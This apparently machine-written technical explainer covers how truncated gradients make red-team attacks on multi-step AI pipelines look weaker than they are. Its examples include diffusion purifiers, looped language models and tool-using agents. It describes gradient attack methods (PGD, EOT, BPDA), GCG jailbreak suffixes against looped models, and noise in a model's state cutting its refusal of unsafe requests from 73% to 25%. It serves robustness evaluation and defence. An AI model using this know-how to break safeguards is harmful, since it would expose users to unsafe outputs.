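# How truncated gradients mislead red-teaming of long multi-step AI pipelines

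## Gradient attacks on multi-step systems and what truncation leaves out

*MimicDiffusion* (Song and Lai, 2023) reported that an image classifier kept about 92% accuracy under attack when a diffusion model, which builds images by removing noise step by step, re-created every image before classification. *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) restored gradient paths that the original evaluation had lost, and counted an image as broken if any of 128 random runs of the defence failed on it. Measured this way, accuracy was less than 5%.

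Red-teaming means attacking an AI system to find out how it fails. Evaluators who have a system's weights and code usually do this with gradients. They compute how a measure of the system's error responds to small changes in the input, then alter the input in the direction that raises the error fastest. Standard software computes this gradient automatically for a network that turns input into output in a single pass, but systems that take many steps are harder to differentiate.

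A pipeline is a system that produces its output in T steps, where each step takes the previous step's state as input. Such systems are now common. A diffusion model may run a hundred denoising steps for one image. The language model in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025) passes its internal state through the same block of layers repeatedly, up to 50 times according to *LoopCoder-v2* (2026). Fine-tuning is a long series of weight updates, and an AI agent makes one tool call after another.

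Evaluators often differentiate through only part of a pipeline, which gives them a truncated gradient. The forward pass still runs every step, so the output and the error are correct, and evaluators can't tell from the output that part of the derivative is missing.

### The standard attack

An adversarial perturbation is a change, chosen by an attacker, that makes a system fail on an input it would otherwise handle. For images the usual limit on its size is a bound on how far any single pixel value may move, often 8/255 of the full range. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, express the attacker's problem as a maximisation:

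$$\max_{d \in S} L(x + d,\, y)$$

Here $x$ is the input, $y$ its correct label, $d$ the perturbation, $S$ the set of perturbations within the limit, and $L$ the loss, a number that grows as the system's answer gets worse. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard way to search for the maximum. It starts at a random point in $S$ and repeats the update

$$d_{i+1} = \Pi_S\big(d_i + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_d L(x + d_i,\, y))\big)$$

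where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi_S$ brings a perturbation that has left $S$ back inside it. (The name comes from descent on the negative loss; the attack climbs.) The index $i$ counts iterations of the attack, and each iteration needs at least one full run of the pipeline with all its T steps.

The sign function keeps only the gradient's direction in each coordinate, so a gradient that is too small by a constant factor produces the same update. But a gradient with the wrong sign in many coordinates pushes the perturbation the wrong way, and a gradient of exactly zero does not move it.

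PGD is trusted partly because of an experiment in which Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final loss values clustered tightly, with no outliers, and the researchers conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would find much better maxima. But the networks they tested classify an image in one pass, and the exact gradient was available, so the experiment doesn't show how well PGD works with a truncated gradient.

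How much the attacker knows is part of the definition of the test. In a white-box attack, as Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, define it, the attacker has the network's architecture and weights and the details of the defence. The attacker does not know which random numbers the defence will draw at test time, only their distribution. An adaptive attack is one that someone designs with knowledge of the particular defence under test. Taking a stock attack on a classifier and ignoring the purifier in front of it is therefore not adaptive, even if the attacker has every weight on disk. (A purifier is a generative model, usually a diffusion model, that cleans an input before a classifier receives it.)

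Diffusion purifiers draw fresh noise on every run, so the gradient from a single run is itself random. Expectation over transformation (EOT) deals with this by averaging over $n$ runs:

$$\nabla_d\, \mathbb{E}_r\big[L_r(x+d,\, y)\big] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \nabla_d L_{r_j}(x+d,\, y)$$

where each $r_j$ is one independent draw of the system's randomness. Averaging reduces noise in the estimate. It does nothing about terms that are missing from every run, and an evaluator who raises $n$ on a truncated gradient gets a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

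The usual summary of the result is robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the system still classifies correctly under attack.

### The gradient as a sum over steps

Let $s_0, s_1, \ldots, s_T$ be the states of the pipeline. Each step computes

$$s_{t+1} = f_t(s_t, d), \qquad t = 0, \ldots, T-1$$

and the loss $L(s_T)$ depends on the last state only. The starting state $s_0$ may also depend on $d$.

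Suppose $d$ changes slightly. At step $t$ the change has a direct effect on the next state, given by the local derivative $\partial f_t / \partial d$. That effect then travels through all the remaining steps to the loss. The quantity that converts a small change in an intermediate state into a change in the final loss is the backward signal, $b_t = \partial L / \partial s_t$. Software computes it from the end of the pipeline towards the beginning:

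$$b_T = \frac{\partial L}{\partial s_T}, \qquad b_t = b_{t+1}\,\frac{\partial f_t}{\partial s_t}$$

Small effects add up, so the full gradient is a sum with one term for each place where $d$ acts:

$$g = b_0\,\frac{\partial s_0}{\partial d} + \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} b_{t+1}\,\frac{\partial f_t}{\partial d}$$

*Unbiasing Truncated Backpropagation Through Time* (Tallec and Ollivier, 2017) gives the same decomposition for recurrent neural networks, with the network's weights in place of $d$.

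An evaluator who propagates the gradient through a window of only the last $k$ steps obtains

$$g_k = \sum_{t=T-k}^{T-1} b_{t+1}\,\frac{\partial f_t}{\partial d}$$

In a three-step pipeline, the full gradient is $b_3\,\partial f_2/\partial d + b_2\,\partial f_1/\partial d + b_1\,\partial f_0/\partial d + b_0\,\partial s_0/\partial d$, and a one-step window keeps only the first term. In code, a single call can truncate the gradient by detaching $s_{T-k}$ from the record of operations the software keeps for the backward pass.

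Every term inside the window is exact, because the backward signal starts at the loss and reaches those steps before it reaches the cut. The error in a clean truncation therefore comes entirely from the omitted terms. The lost gradient, $\lVert g - g_k \rVert / \lVert g \rVert$, measures this error relative to the full gradient. It is 0 when the window keeps everything and 1 when $g_k$ is zero, and it can exceed 1 if the terms outside the window largely cancel those inside.

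### Where the perturbation enters

A truncation window that is harmless to an attack on one pipeline can make an attack on another fail. The outcome depends on the local derivatives $\partial f_t/\partial d$, which are zero at every step that does not take the perturbation as a direct input. Three diffusion purifiers for images illustrate the different cases.

DiffPure mixes the input image with Gaussian noise and then denoises the result. Denoising takes 100 steps with the settings that Kassis and colleagues use for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes. The perturbation enters only through $s_0$, because the denoising steps receive nothing else from the image. The sum therefore reduces to the single term $b_0\,\partial s_0/\partial d$. Any window shorter than the whole pipeline excludes this term, so the truncated gradient is exactly zero, whether the window covers 5 steps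 or 99.

An attack with a zero gradient fails so plainly that evaluators will notice, so they replace the missing derivative with an approximation. One option is BPDA (backward pass differentiable approximation), which runs the purifier unchanged but uses the derivative of a simpler function, often the identity, in the backward pass. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) finds the identity a poor match for diffusion purifiers, which alter even clean images considerably. Another option is to differentiate through a shorter copy of the process. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) does this when it uses PGD and EOT to attack the purifier GDMP with guidance switched off. The copy has 6 denoising steps, each larger than the defence's own. Either substitute produces a non-zero gradient and an attack that appears to run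 normally, so the remaining error is harder to spot than a zero gradient.

In its guided form, GDMP adds a correction at each denoising step that pulls the current state towards the perturbed input, so that the purified image keeps the input's content. The correction is the gradient of a distance between the current state and the input. The perturbed input therefore appears in $s_0$ and again in every $f_t$, and the full gradient has a term for each appearance. Truncating the gradient leaves a partial sum of these terms, which is finite and non-zero but may or may not point in a useful direction.

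In GDMP, the gradient can also lose terms without any cut between steps. Because the correction is itself a gradient, differentiating through it requires second derivatives, and automatic differentiation software does not keep the information for these by default. Kassis and colleagues point out that a simple implementation follows only the path from state to state and ignores the paths through the correction. Its backward pass visits all T steps but still returns a truncated gradient, so an evaluator who checks only that the pass reaches the first step will miss the error.

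Looped language models belong in the same category if every pass through the block receives the embedded prompt. If only the first pass receives it, they behave like DiffPure.

Song and Lai's MimicDiffusion starts from pure noise and uses the input image only as guidance, from the point where 50% of the steps remain to the point where 20% remain. In a run of 100 steps, the first 50 do not depend on the image, so a window over the last 50 gives the full gradient, as long as the code keeps the derivatives of the guidance. A window over the last 19 steps gives zero because the guidance ends before they begin. Windows of intermediate length give part of the gradient.

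The window's required length depends on the distance from the loss back to the earliest step where the perturbation has a direct effect, rather than on the length of the whole pipeline. If an agent opens an attacker's document at the fortieth of fifty tool calls, the window needs to cover about ten or eleven steps, provided that nothing in the first thirty-nine depended on the document.

MimicDiffusion's original evaluation went badly wrong because guidance is the only route from the image to the output, so code that drops the guidance derivatives computes a gradient with no correct term. GDMP also has a path through the starting state, which the same mistake leaves intact.

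### Why a failed attack proves little

A successful attack is easy to verify. The evaluator checks that the perturbation is within the limit, runs the complete pipeline forward and looks at the output. If the system fails, the weakness exists, whether the gradient used to find it was full, truncated or wrong. A failed attack has at least two possible explanations. There may be no perturbation within the limit that works, or the search may have missed one that does.

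Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, treat the robust accuracy measured by an attack as an upper bound on the true value, because a search that misses the worst perturbation reaches a lower loss than that perturbation would. For a fixed set of test inputs and a fixed scoring rule, better attacks can only lower the bound. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) gives an example on CIFAR-10, where DiffPure's creators reported 70.64% using estimated gradients and later evaluators got around 46.84% using full gradients and EOT.

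Even an attack that uses exact gradients gives only an upper bound on a system's accuracy under attack. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) describes attacks on web-page images that an agent reads, with exact gradients through every denoising step. Continuing the attack on 20 pages to 180 iterations and adding a restart lowered accuracy under one of the purifiers by a further 15 points. The sample is small and the interval is wide (2.5 to 30 points), but the search was clearly unfinished when the evaluators recorded the first score.

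An evaluator can sometimes tell that an attack's failure is not evidence of robustness. In *Keep It Real* (2025), an attack on a diffusion purifier left accuracy at 69%. Adding random noise to the images gave comparable results, and the paper concludes that the gradients carried no usable signal. Without that comparison, an evaluator might have taken the 69% as a measure of robustness.

An evaluation understates vulnerability if it reports less attack success than the stated attacker could achieve against the deployed system, and overstates vulnerability if it reports more. A truncated gradient alone can cause understatement by making the search worse, but it cannot cause overstatement, because the final forward check does not use the gradient. Overstatement requires some other fault, such as scoring the attack on a shortened copy of the pipeline or allowing it more random tries than the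 real attacker would get.

The field learned to distrust failed attacks from a series of re-evaluations. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a single conference, ICLR 2018, that claimed white-box robustness without a formal proof. Seven of them relied on what the paper calls obfuscated gradients: the defence left attackers without a useful gradient, although working perturbations still existed. New attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partially. The paper distinguishes three causes:

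- *Shattered gradients* do not exist or are incorrect, because of non-differentiable operations or numerical instability.
- *Stochastic gradients* vary with the defence's random choices, so a single sample misleads.
- *Exploding or vanishing gradients* often come from defences that evaluate a network repeatedly and feed each output into the next evaluation, which amounts to one extremely deep network.

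That last description fits every pipeline, and a diffusion purifier that also applies JPEG compression can have all three problems at once. Truncation comes from how someone wrote the attack, whereas obfuscation comes from how someone built the defence. In both cases the attack stalls and accuracy stays high, so a reader cannot tell either one from real robustness by looking at the robust-accuracy figure.

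Adaptive attacks became routine after 2018, but the errors continued. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented all thirteen defences they selected, almost all of which their creators had already tested with adaptive attacks. The successful attacks needed no new techniques. Croce and colleagues later tested nine defences that run an iterative procedure or otherwise adapt at inference time, much like the purifiers above. The reported robust accuracy was too high for all nine, and the largest correction lowered one defence's figure from 65.07% to 12.6%. Both groups chose which defences to study, so their results do not give a failure rate for the field, and nearly all the targets were image classifiers. The results do show that a competent team's failure to break its own system is weak evidence that the system is robust.

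### Where truncation came from and why evaluators use it

Truncation began as a training method. Recurrent neural networks process a sequence one element at a time, and backpropagation through time trains them by treating each time step as a layer of one deep network. This takes a lot of memory and computation for long sequences. Truncated backpropagation through time reduces the burden by cutting the gradient after a fixed number of steps, while the network's state still carries forward across the cut. *An Efficient Gradient-Based Algorithm for On-Line Training of Recurrent Network Trajectories* (Williams and Peng, 1990) already describes the method as widely used.

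Truncation biases the gradient, meaning that the average truncated gradient differs from the true one. In *Adaptively Truncating Backpropagation Through Time to Control Gradient Bias*, Aicher, Foti and Fox (2019) note that practitioners choose the cut-off by rule of thumb, hoping it exceeds the network's memory, and that a fixed cut-off does not, in general, guarantee a bound on the bias.

This gamble is more reasonable in training than in an attack for two reasons. First, recurrent networks usually have a loss at every time step and use their weights at every step, so each segment between cuts supplies its own learning signal. A pipeline under attack typically has a single loss at the end, and the perturbation may act only at the beginning. Second, when truncation ruins a training run, the model performs badly and its developers look for the cause, whereas a ruined attack makes the system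 under test look robust, so its developers may have little reason to look further.

Evaluators most often cite memory as the reason for not computing the full gradient. Standard differentiation stores the intermediate results of every step until the backward pass has used them, so memory use grows in proportion to the number of steps, T. *ADBM* (2024) gives this as the obstacle to a full gradient for DiffPure, and *Sample-Specific Noise Injection* calls the gradient of the complete defence impossible to calculate. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) uses a surrogate, a coarser version of the process with fewer and larger steps, which is short enough to differentiate directly. Kassis and colleagues illustrate the saving with 10 steps instead of 100.

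Time also limits these attacks. An attack with 100 iterations and 10 EOT samples on a 100-step purifier runs the denoising network up to 100,000 times for one image, not counting the backward passes. In *Keep It Real*, an attack on a 9-step purifier took two days on two A100 graphics processors, a rate of 16 images per processor per day. A shorter window does not remove the forward passes.

Some steps also have no useful derivative, no matter how much compute is available. For example, JPEG compression rounds numbers, and an agent's tool call may pass through a web server. For these steps, the evaluator must either substitute an approximate derivative or search for attacks without one.

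In many purification tests, limited memory alone no longer justifies truncating the gradient. Checkpointing stores only some of the states and recomputes the others during the backward pass, which keeps the gradient exact but requires more computation. *ADBM* used it to attack DiffPure in 2024. The attacks in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* use it for every denoising step of the diffusion purifiers tested, and they approximate the derivative of only one step in those defences, JPEG compression.

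## Estimating how much gradient a short window drops

Evaluators who inherit attack code with a short window, or who cannot run a full backward pass at every iteration, need to know how much of the gradient is missing. That depends mainly on whether the backward signal grows or fades as it moves back from the loss, which is easiest to see in a pipeline whose state is a single number.

### A pipeline with one number as its state

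Let the state follow $s_{t+1} = a s_t + d$, with a fixed starting state and the final state as the loss. Each step multiplies the current state by $a$ and adds the perturbation again. What the last step adds reaches the loss unchanged, and what a step $j$ places earlier adds arrives multiplied by $a^j$. For positive $a$ other than 1, the full and truncated gradients are therefore

$$g = \sum_{j=0}^{T-1} a^j = \frac{1-a^T}{1-a}, \qquad g_k = \sum_{j=0}^{k-1} a^j = \frac{1-a^k}{1-a}$$

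and the lost gradient is

$$\frac{g - g_k}{g} = \frac{a^k - a^T}{1 - a^T}$$

In a pipeline of 32 steps, a 4-step window drops about 41% of the gradient if $a = 0.8$. If $a = 1.25$, it drops about 99.9%, because the earliest steps have the largest effect. At $a = 1$, all steps count equally and the window drops 28/32, or 87.5%. To get the dropped share below 5%, an evaluator needs a window of 14 steps at $a = 0.8$ and all 32 steps at $a = 1.25$, where leaving out just the first step drops 20%.

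Doubling the pipeline to 64 steps hardly changes the fraction of the gradient that the window drops when $a = 0.8$, because the extra steps are far from the loss and their effects have faded. When $a = 1.25$, the window drops an even larger fraction.

Truncation does not harm sign-based PGD in this example. Every contribution is positive, so the truncated gradient has the correct sign whether the window drops 41% or 99.9% of the gradient, and the attack makes the same updates as it would with the full gradient. But an image or a prompt has many coordinates, each with its own sum of contributions. Where those contributions differ in sign, omitting some of them can reverse the sign of the sum.

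The lost gradient thus measures how much of the gradient is missing, which is only loosely related to how much weaker the attack becomes. If the lost gradient is $\delta < 1$, the cosine of the angle between the truncated and full gradients is at least $\sqrt{1-\delta^2}$, or 0.91 when $\delta = 0.41$. A small enough step along the truncated gradient is then guaranteed to raise the loss, but a step that keeps only the gradient's signs is not.

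The formula also assumes that $d$ enters at every step. If $d$ enters only at the start, as in DiffPure, any window shorter than the full pipeline drops 100% of the gradient, whatever the value of $a$.

### Bounds for a signal that fades

Real pipelines have no single factor $a$, but if the backward signal fades at some minimum rate, the same geometric sum limits the error. Aicher and colleagues prove this for recurrent networks under two assumptions:

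- From some distance $\tau$ before the loss, the expected norm of the backward signal shrinks by at least a factor $\beta < 1$ with each further step back.
- The norm of each step's derivative with respect to the weights never exceeds a constant $M$.

In an attack, the perturbation takes the place of the weights in the second assumption. Write $\varphi_\tau$ for the norm of the backward signal $\tau$ steps before the end. For any window $k \ge \tau$,

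$$\lVert \mathbb{E}[g_k] - g \rVert \;\le\; M\,\mathbb{E}[\varphi_\tau]\,\frac{\beta^{\,k-\tau}}{1-\beta}$$

Here $g$ is the expected full gradient. Dividing this by a lower estimate of $g$'s norm gives a bound on the relative error, as long as the estimate is positive.

The denominator $1-\beta$ matters a lot when the signal fades slowly. At $\beta = 0.9$, the omitted terms can total as much as ten times the largest one, so an evaluator cannot assume the total is small just because the first omitted step contributes little.

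The first assumption concerns an average, so individual steps may still amplify the signal. One of the paper's examples is a network that amplifies differences at every step except when certain inputs reset its state. If resets are frequent enough, the expected signal still fades.

The same paper shows that when training uses gradient descent with a relative gradient error of at most $\delta < 1$, the convergence bound worsens by a factor of $1/(1-\delta)$. This factor is about 1.7 for an error of 41% and 10 for an error of 90%. The theorem does not cover PGD because PGD discards the gradient's magnitude in every coordinate.

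Shaban, Cheng and colleagues (2018), in *Truncated Back-propagation for Bilevel Optimization*, study a pipeline that is itself an optimisation: each step is one update of gradient descent on an inner objective, and the outer problem adjusts settings of that objective. Suppose that the inner objective curves upwards by at least $\alpha$ in every direction (strong convexity), and that the step size $\gamma$ is at most the reciprocal of its largest curvature. Each step back then shrinks the signal by at least a factor $1-\gamma\alpha$, and

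$$\lVert g_k - g \rVert \;\le\; \frac{(1-\gamma\alpha)^k}{\gamma\alpha}\,\lVert b_T \rVert\, M$$

where $b_T$ is the backward signal at the final state and $M$ again limits the local derivatives. If the strong convexity holds only around the last few states, the factor $1/(\gamma\alpha)$ gives way to $2^{T-k+1}$, since updates outside the convex region can nearly double the signal. For 32 steps and a window of 4, that factor exceeds 500 million, and the bound no longer tells the evaluator anything.

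With global strong convexity and some further conditions, Shaban and colleagues also prove that a one-step window gives a useful direction. Their proof requires the outer loss to depend on the adjusted variable only, or almost only, through the pipeline. Otherwise optimisation with the truncated gradient may never settle at a stationary point, and they construct a case where it doesn't. Attacks that penalise the perturbation's size add a term that depends on the perturbation directly. The gradient of this term is exact while the gradient through the pipeline is incomplete, so the attack can give the two the wrong relative weights.

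An evaluator has to measure how the signal fades, because these assumptions can't be checked by reading a pipeline's code. Aicher and colleagues backpropagate through a window much longer than the one they intend to use and estimate $\beta$ from the farthest tenth of that longer window. In networks with large states and no regularisation, their estimates were often close to or above 1, which would require impractically long windows. Most directions in the state faded quickly, but the few that didn't dominated the norm. Slow directions that have no influence on the weights don't matter to the error, so the paper suggests weighting each direction by its effect on the gradient of interest.

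### Measurements on nine looped language models

Developers of looped language models often save memory by training them through only the last few loops (passes through the shared block of layers). In October 2026, Merin (2026), in *How Much Gradient Does Truncated Backprop Lose in Looped Transformers?*, measured what this omits on nine such models. The gradients are those of the ordinary next-token loss with respect to the models' weights, for use in training. The procedure works for any window and needs one full backward pass per text:

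1. Run the full backward pass with the weights frozen, and record the backward signal after every loop.
2. Multiply each recorded signal by that loop's own derivative with respect to the weights. This gives the loop's contribution to the gradient.
3. Add up the contributions, starting from the loop farthest from the output. Each partial sum is what one particular window would omit, and its norm divided by that of the full gradient is the lost gradient for that window.

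For 32 texts on Huginn, a model with 3.5 billion parameters, this took 52 minutes at 8 loops and 2.6 hours at 64 on a single T4, an old, modest graphics processor. Those times include separate truncated passes that Merin ran for comparison. An evaluator without enough compute for full gradients over thousands of attack iterations may well have enough for a few dozen inputs.

Fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the backward signal's size in the same pass gives $\rho$, the average factor by which the signal changes per loop. If the signal fades steadily and the pipeline is much longer than the window, the scalar formula reduces to $\rho^k$. The table gives the median measured loss over texts for three windows, with the rule's prediction in brackets. The two SmolLM2 models are ordinary small models that Merin converted into looped ones, and the last two rows show models of about 304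 million parameters by Huang and colleagues. The rule gives no prediction for Ouro, whose signal grows, or for the models in the last two rows, which have too few loops.

| Model | Loops | $\rho$ | Window of 1 | Window of 2 | Window of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn-3.5B | 32 | 0.88 | 90% (88%) | 80% (77%) | 62% (59%) |
| Parcae-1.3B | 16 | 0.84 | 80% (84%) | 65% (71%) | 47% (51%) |
| Parcae-370m | 16 | 0.81 | 82% (81%) | 67% (66%) | 45% (43%) |
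| Parcae-140m | 16 | 0.80 | 81% (80%) | 66% (64%) | 42% (41%) |
| SmolLM2, conversion A | 8 | 0.35 | 30% (35%) | 11% (12%) | 1.5% (1.5%) |
| SmolLM2, conversion B | 8 | 0.38 | 32% (38%) | 12% (15%) | 2.1% (2.2%) |
| Ouro-1.4B | 4 | 1.88 | 92% | 81% | 0% (full gradient) |
| Huang, varying loop count | 5 | 0.80 | 77% | 60% | 30% |
| Huang, fixed loop count | 5 | 0.85 | 83% | 70% | 37% |

A window of 4 loops keeps almost everything in the SmolLM2 conversions and drops more than half of Huginn's gradient. Huginn's developers train it through the last 8 loops, and even that window omits 36% when the model runs for 32. (For Huginn and Parcae-1.3B, the measurements cover only part of the loop's weights. On two other models, that part and the full set of weights agreed to within 0.025.)

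Once the number of loops is well above the window, adding more hardly changes the fraction of the gradient dropped. On Parcae-140m, a window of 4 dropped 42% of the gradient at 16 loops, 44% at 32, and 43% at both 64 and 128. On Huginn, that fraction changed by at most about 0.03 between 32 and 64 loops. These models' states settle as they loop, so the last few loops work on nearly the same states whether the model has run 32 loops or 64, and the added loops are too far from the loss to contribute much. For a pipeline that settles like this, an evaluator can measure a shorter run and apply the result to a longer one.

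### Where the simple rule fails

A $\rho$ fitted at one loop count does not apply at another. On Parcae-140m it rose from 0.80 at 16 loops to 0.87 at 64, although the signal near the output had not changed. A longer run adds loops farther from the output to the fit, and the signal fades more slowly there, much like the slow directions that Aicher and colleagues encountered. At 64 loops, $\rho^4$ predicts a loss of 58%, but the measured loss is 43%. Such an overestimate only wastes compute, because it leads the evaluator to pick a longer window than necessary.

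In principle the rule can also err the other way, because it is based on the size of the backward signal, while the lost gradient depends on how the loops' contributions add up. Merin shows that even if no two contributions oppose each other, the true loss can differ from $\rho^k$ by a factor of up to $\sqrt{(1+\rho)/(1-\rho)}$ in either direction, which is about 3.5 at $\rho = 0.85$. For the six models where the rule applies, the measured losses at the loop counts in the table were much closer, from 18% below the rule to 13% above it.

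The signal grows on Ouro, by a factor of about four across the last loop and 1.2 to 1.4 across each earlier one. Keeping two of its four loops drops 81% of the gradient, and keeping three drops 71%. Ouro was also the only model measured that doesn't feed the prompt back in at every loop. Such a model would lose information about the prompt if its early states faded, which may explain why the signal doesn't shrink. Merin did not test this explanation, and it would not account for growth as fast as Ouro's.

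Medians can hide individual inputs whose signal grows. On Parcae-1.3B, the signal grew for 3 of 32 texts, and on Parcae-370m one text lost nearly all of its gradient at every loop count. Such inputs matter more for attacks than for training because an attack on a single input depends only on that input's gradient. An evaluator should therefore look at the spread across inputs, especially those on which the attack failed. For an attack that uses one perturbation on many inputs, the average gradient matters, and a few inputs can dominate it. When Merin averaged Parcae-140m's gradients without limiting their size, the measured loss of gradient was 100% for every window.

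Worst-case calculations cannot replace measurement. One loop can multiply a small change in the state by at most about 14 in Huginn and 30 in Parcae-1.3B. A bound built from those factors would suggest explosive growth, but the signal fades in both models.

The result also depends on the model version and the kind of text. Switching between encyclopedia articles and maths problems changed it by up to 0.12. After 300 steps of fine-tuning, it had fallen by 0.07 to 0.22 on three of the four models Merin followed.

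### How much a given loss matters

Two truncated gradients can have the same lost gradient for different reasons. If $r$ is the size of the truncated gradient relative to the full one and $\theta$ the angle between them,

$$\text{lost gradient}^2 = 1 + r^2 - 2r\cos\theta$$

so a gradient that is merely too short can score as badly as one that points elsewhere. Merin produced a case of this by mixing each loop's output with its input, which slows the fading. On a SmolLM2 conversion treated this way, a window of 1 lost 66%, with a relative size of 0.44 and a cosine of 0.87. On unmodified Parcae-140m at 32 loops, a window of 2 lost 65%, with a relative size of 0.60 and a cosine of 0.78.

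When Merin fine-tuned both models with those windows, truncation removed about 1% of the benefit of training the loop for SmolLM2 and 10% for Parcae. One possible reason is that the optimiser, Adam, divides each weight's update by the recent size of its gradient, which cancels most of a uniform shrinkage. Sign-based PGD cancels it completely. But Merin proposed this explanation after seeing the results, and a prediction of the lost benefit based only on the gradient's direction then did poorly on the two models by Huang and colleagues. A prediction based on the lost gradient did no better on them than assuming they would lose the same share of the benefit as Parcae at the same window.

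So nobody has a tested formula for predicting damage from the amount of gradient lost, even in training, where the question has been studied most. A very small gradient loss is reassuring, since small losses came with little damage in every setting that Merin trained. A large loss is a reason to investigate further, but it does not show by itself that the attack is weak.

Some developers truncate because it pays, and a study from the same month shows when it does. Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Truncate or Not?*, carried out 592 training runs on looped models with up to 919 million parameters (not counting embeddings) and 16 loops, varying the number of loops and the window separately. They fitted a formula in which a model with $T$ loops and a window of $k$ performs as if its looped block had

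$$\exp\!\big[c\,(1 - T^{-p}\,k^{-q})\big]$$

times as many parameters, with $c \approx 1.11$, $p \approx 0.24$ and $q \approx 1.02$. The larger exponent on $k$ means that extending the window helps far more than adding loops that receive no gradient. In the runs themselves, doubling the loops from $k$ to $2k$ without extending the window changed the loss by less than 0.007 nats (the unit of the training loss) in all 24 combinations of model size and training data compared.

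With the number of loops fixed at 8, the formula gives a best window of 2, which saves 34% of the compute for the same final loss. Developers who can choose both the number of loops and the window do better with fewer loops and the full gradient. For the same compute, four loops with the full gradient reached a loss 0.009 to 0.028 nats lower than eight loops with a window of 2 at all five model sizes.

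An attacker is in the first situation, because the deployed system fixes the number of steps, but this does not make truncation a good choice for attacks. In training, the saved compute goes into a larger model and more data, while in an attack it can only go into more iterations or restarts, all of which use the same incomplete gradient. A model's weights also adapt to truncated updates over thousands of training steps, whereas the system under attack does not change.

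### From weights to prompts

The weights act in every loop, but the prompt may be supplied only at the start. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (Olszowiec, Tomaszewska et al., 2026) compares eight models and divides them into two kinds. In *re-read loops* (Huginn, Parcae and a converted OLMo model), the state starts as random noise and the model receives the embedded prompt at every loop. In *carry loops* (Ouro and LoopUS), the embedded prompt is the starting state, and later loops can use only the prompt information that remains in the state.

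Part of what Merin measured applies directly to an attack on the prompt of a re-read loop. Each loop contributes the backward signal multiplied by a local derivative, which the attack takes with respect to the prompt instead of the weights. The backward signal is the same in both cases for a given input and loss, so it grows or fades in the same way. The finding that extra loops hardly matter should also carry over, provided that the states settle. Xiong and colleagues note that truncated training in their re-read models cuts the gradient to the layers that embed the prompt in the same way as the gradient to the loop's weights. A perturbation of the prompt takes the same route.

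The percentages do not carry over because the local derivatives differ, which changes the relative size of the contributions and the angles at which they add up. One of Merin's side results suggests how much this can matter. As a measure that needs less compute, Merin summed the backward signals without multiplying them by the local derivatives. This sum is exactly the gradient for an attacker who adds the same vector to the state at every loop. The measure came within 0.03 of the loss for the loop's weights on Parcae and Huginn, but was off by up to 0.18 on the models by Huang and colleagues.

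The loss function also differs. Attacks on language models usually maximise the probability of a chosen harmful reply, while Merin used the next-token loss on ordinary text. The prompt changes during the attack, so a measurement on the original prompt may be out of date after some iterations. The remedy is to repeat the three-step procedure with the attack's own loss, both at the start of the attack and later, and to take the derivative with respect to the prompt in the second step.

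For a carry loop, the published percentages for weight gradients understate how much of the prompt's gradient is lost. With a window of 2, Ouro loses 81% of its weight gradient but all of its prompt gradient, because the prompt enters only before the first loop. Ouro's four loops are few enough to differentiate in full. *Safe at One Loop, Risky at Another* (2026) avoids a zero gradient in another way, by running Ouro for 1, 2, 3 or 4 loops and optimising a separate set of prompts at each depth. One of its three methods, GCG, uses gradients to choose which tokens to replace in a suffix to the prompt. The paper then tries every set at all four depths, which tests whether attacks built on a shortened copy of the pipeline transfer to other depths.

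Olszowiec and colleagues also added random noise to each model's starting state at the last position of the prompt. Re-read loops gave broken answers and refusals about as often as before, even with noise 50 times the size of the state. Carry loops collapsed into broken or unrelated text when the noise was 4 times the size of the state. With noise twice the size of the state, Ouro-1.4B still wrote fluently but refused only 25% of unsafe requests, compared with 73% without noise.

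The experiment confirms that the output of re-read loops barely depends on their starting state, as one would expect from a backward signal that fades before reaching it. It does not show that these loops resist attacks on the prompt. In the carry loops, the noise altered the prompt itself, but in the re-read loops it altered only a random starting point, and the loops received the intact prompt again at every pass.

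LoopUS shows that a settled state alone does not justify a short window. Its state settles about as reliably as those of the re-read loops, with late changes less than a quarter the size of early ones for nearly all tokens. But noise in its starting state ruins its answers as easily as it ruins Ouro's. A state can stop changing and still depend heavily on where it started, so an evaluator who checks only the forward pass may choose a window too short to reach the prompt.

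## When the remaining gradient points the wrong way

A perturbation can raise the final loss through the last few steps of a pipeline and lower it through the earlier ones. If the earlier effects are larger in total, a gradient truncated to those last few steps has the wrong sign, and an attack that follows it makes the system perform better.

### A pipeline with two opposing effects

Let the perturbation be a single number $d$ between −1 and 1 that enters each of 40 steps. The state has two parts, both starting at zero. The first responds strongly to $d$ and fades quickly, while the second responds weakly and fades slowly:

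$$u_{t+1} = 0.5\,u_t + d, \qquad v_{t+1} = 0.9\,v_t + 0.3\,d, \qquad L = u_{40} - v_{40}$$

What $d$ adds $j$ steps before the last one changes the final loss by $0.5^j - 0.3 \times 0.9^j$ per unit of $d$. This contribution is 0.70 at the last step, 0.23 one step earlier and 0.007 one step before that. The other 37 contributions are all negative. None of them is larger than 0.15 in size, but together they come to −1.89. A window of $k$ steps gives

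$$g_k = \sum_{j=0}^{k-1}\big(0.5^j - 0.3 \times 0.9^j\big) = 2(1 - 0.5^k) - 3(1 - 0.9^k)$$

The table shows where PGD ends up when it uses this gradient to maximise the loss, and how the final loss compares with the loss at $d = 0$.

| Window | Truncated gradient | Lost gradient | Attack ends at | Change in final loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 173% | $d = 1$ | −0.96 |
| 2 | 0.93 | 197% | $d = 1$ | −0.96 |
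| 3 | 0.94 | 198% | $d = 1$ | −0.96 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 188% | $d = 1$ | −0.96 |
| 10 | 0.04 | 105% | $d = 1$ | −0.96 |
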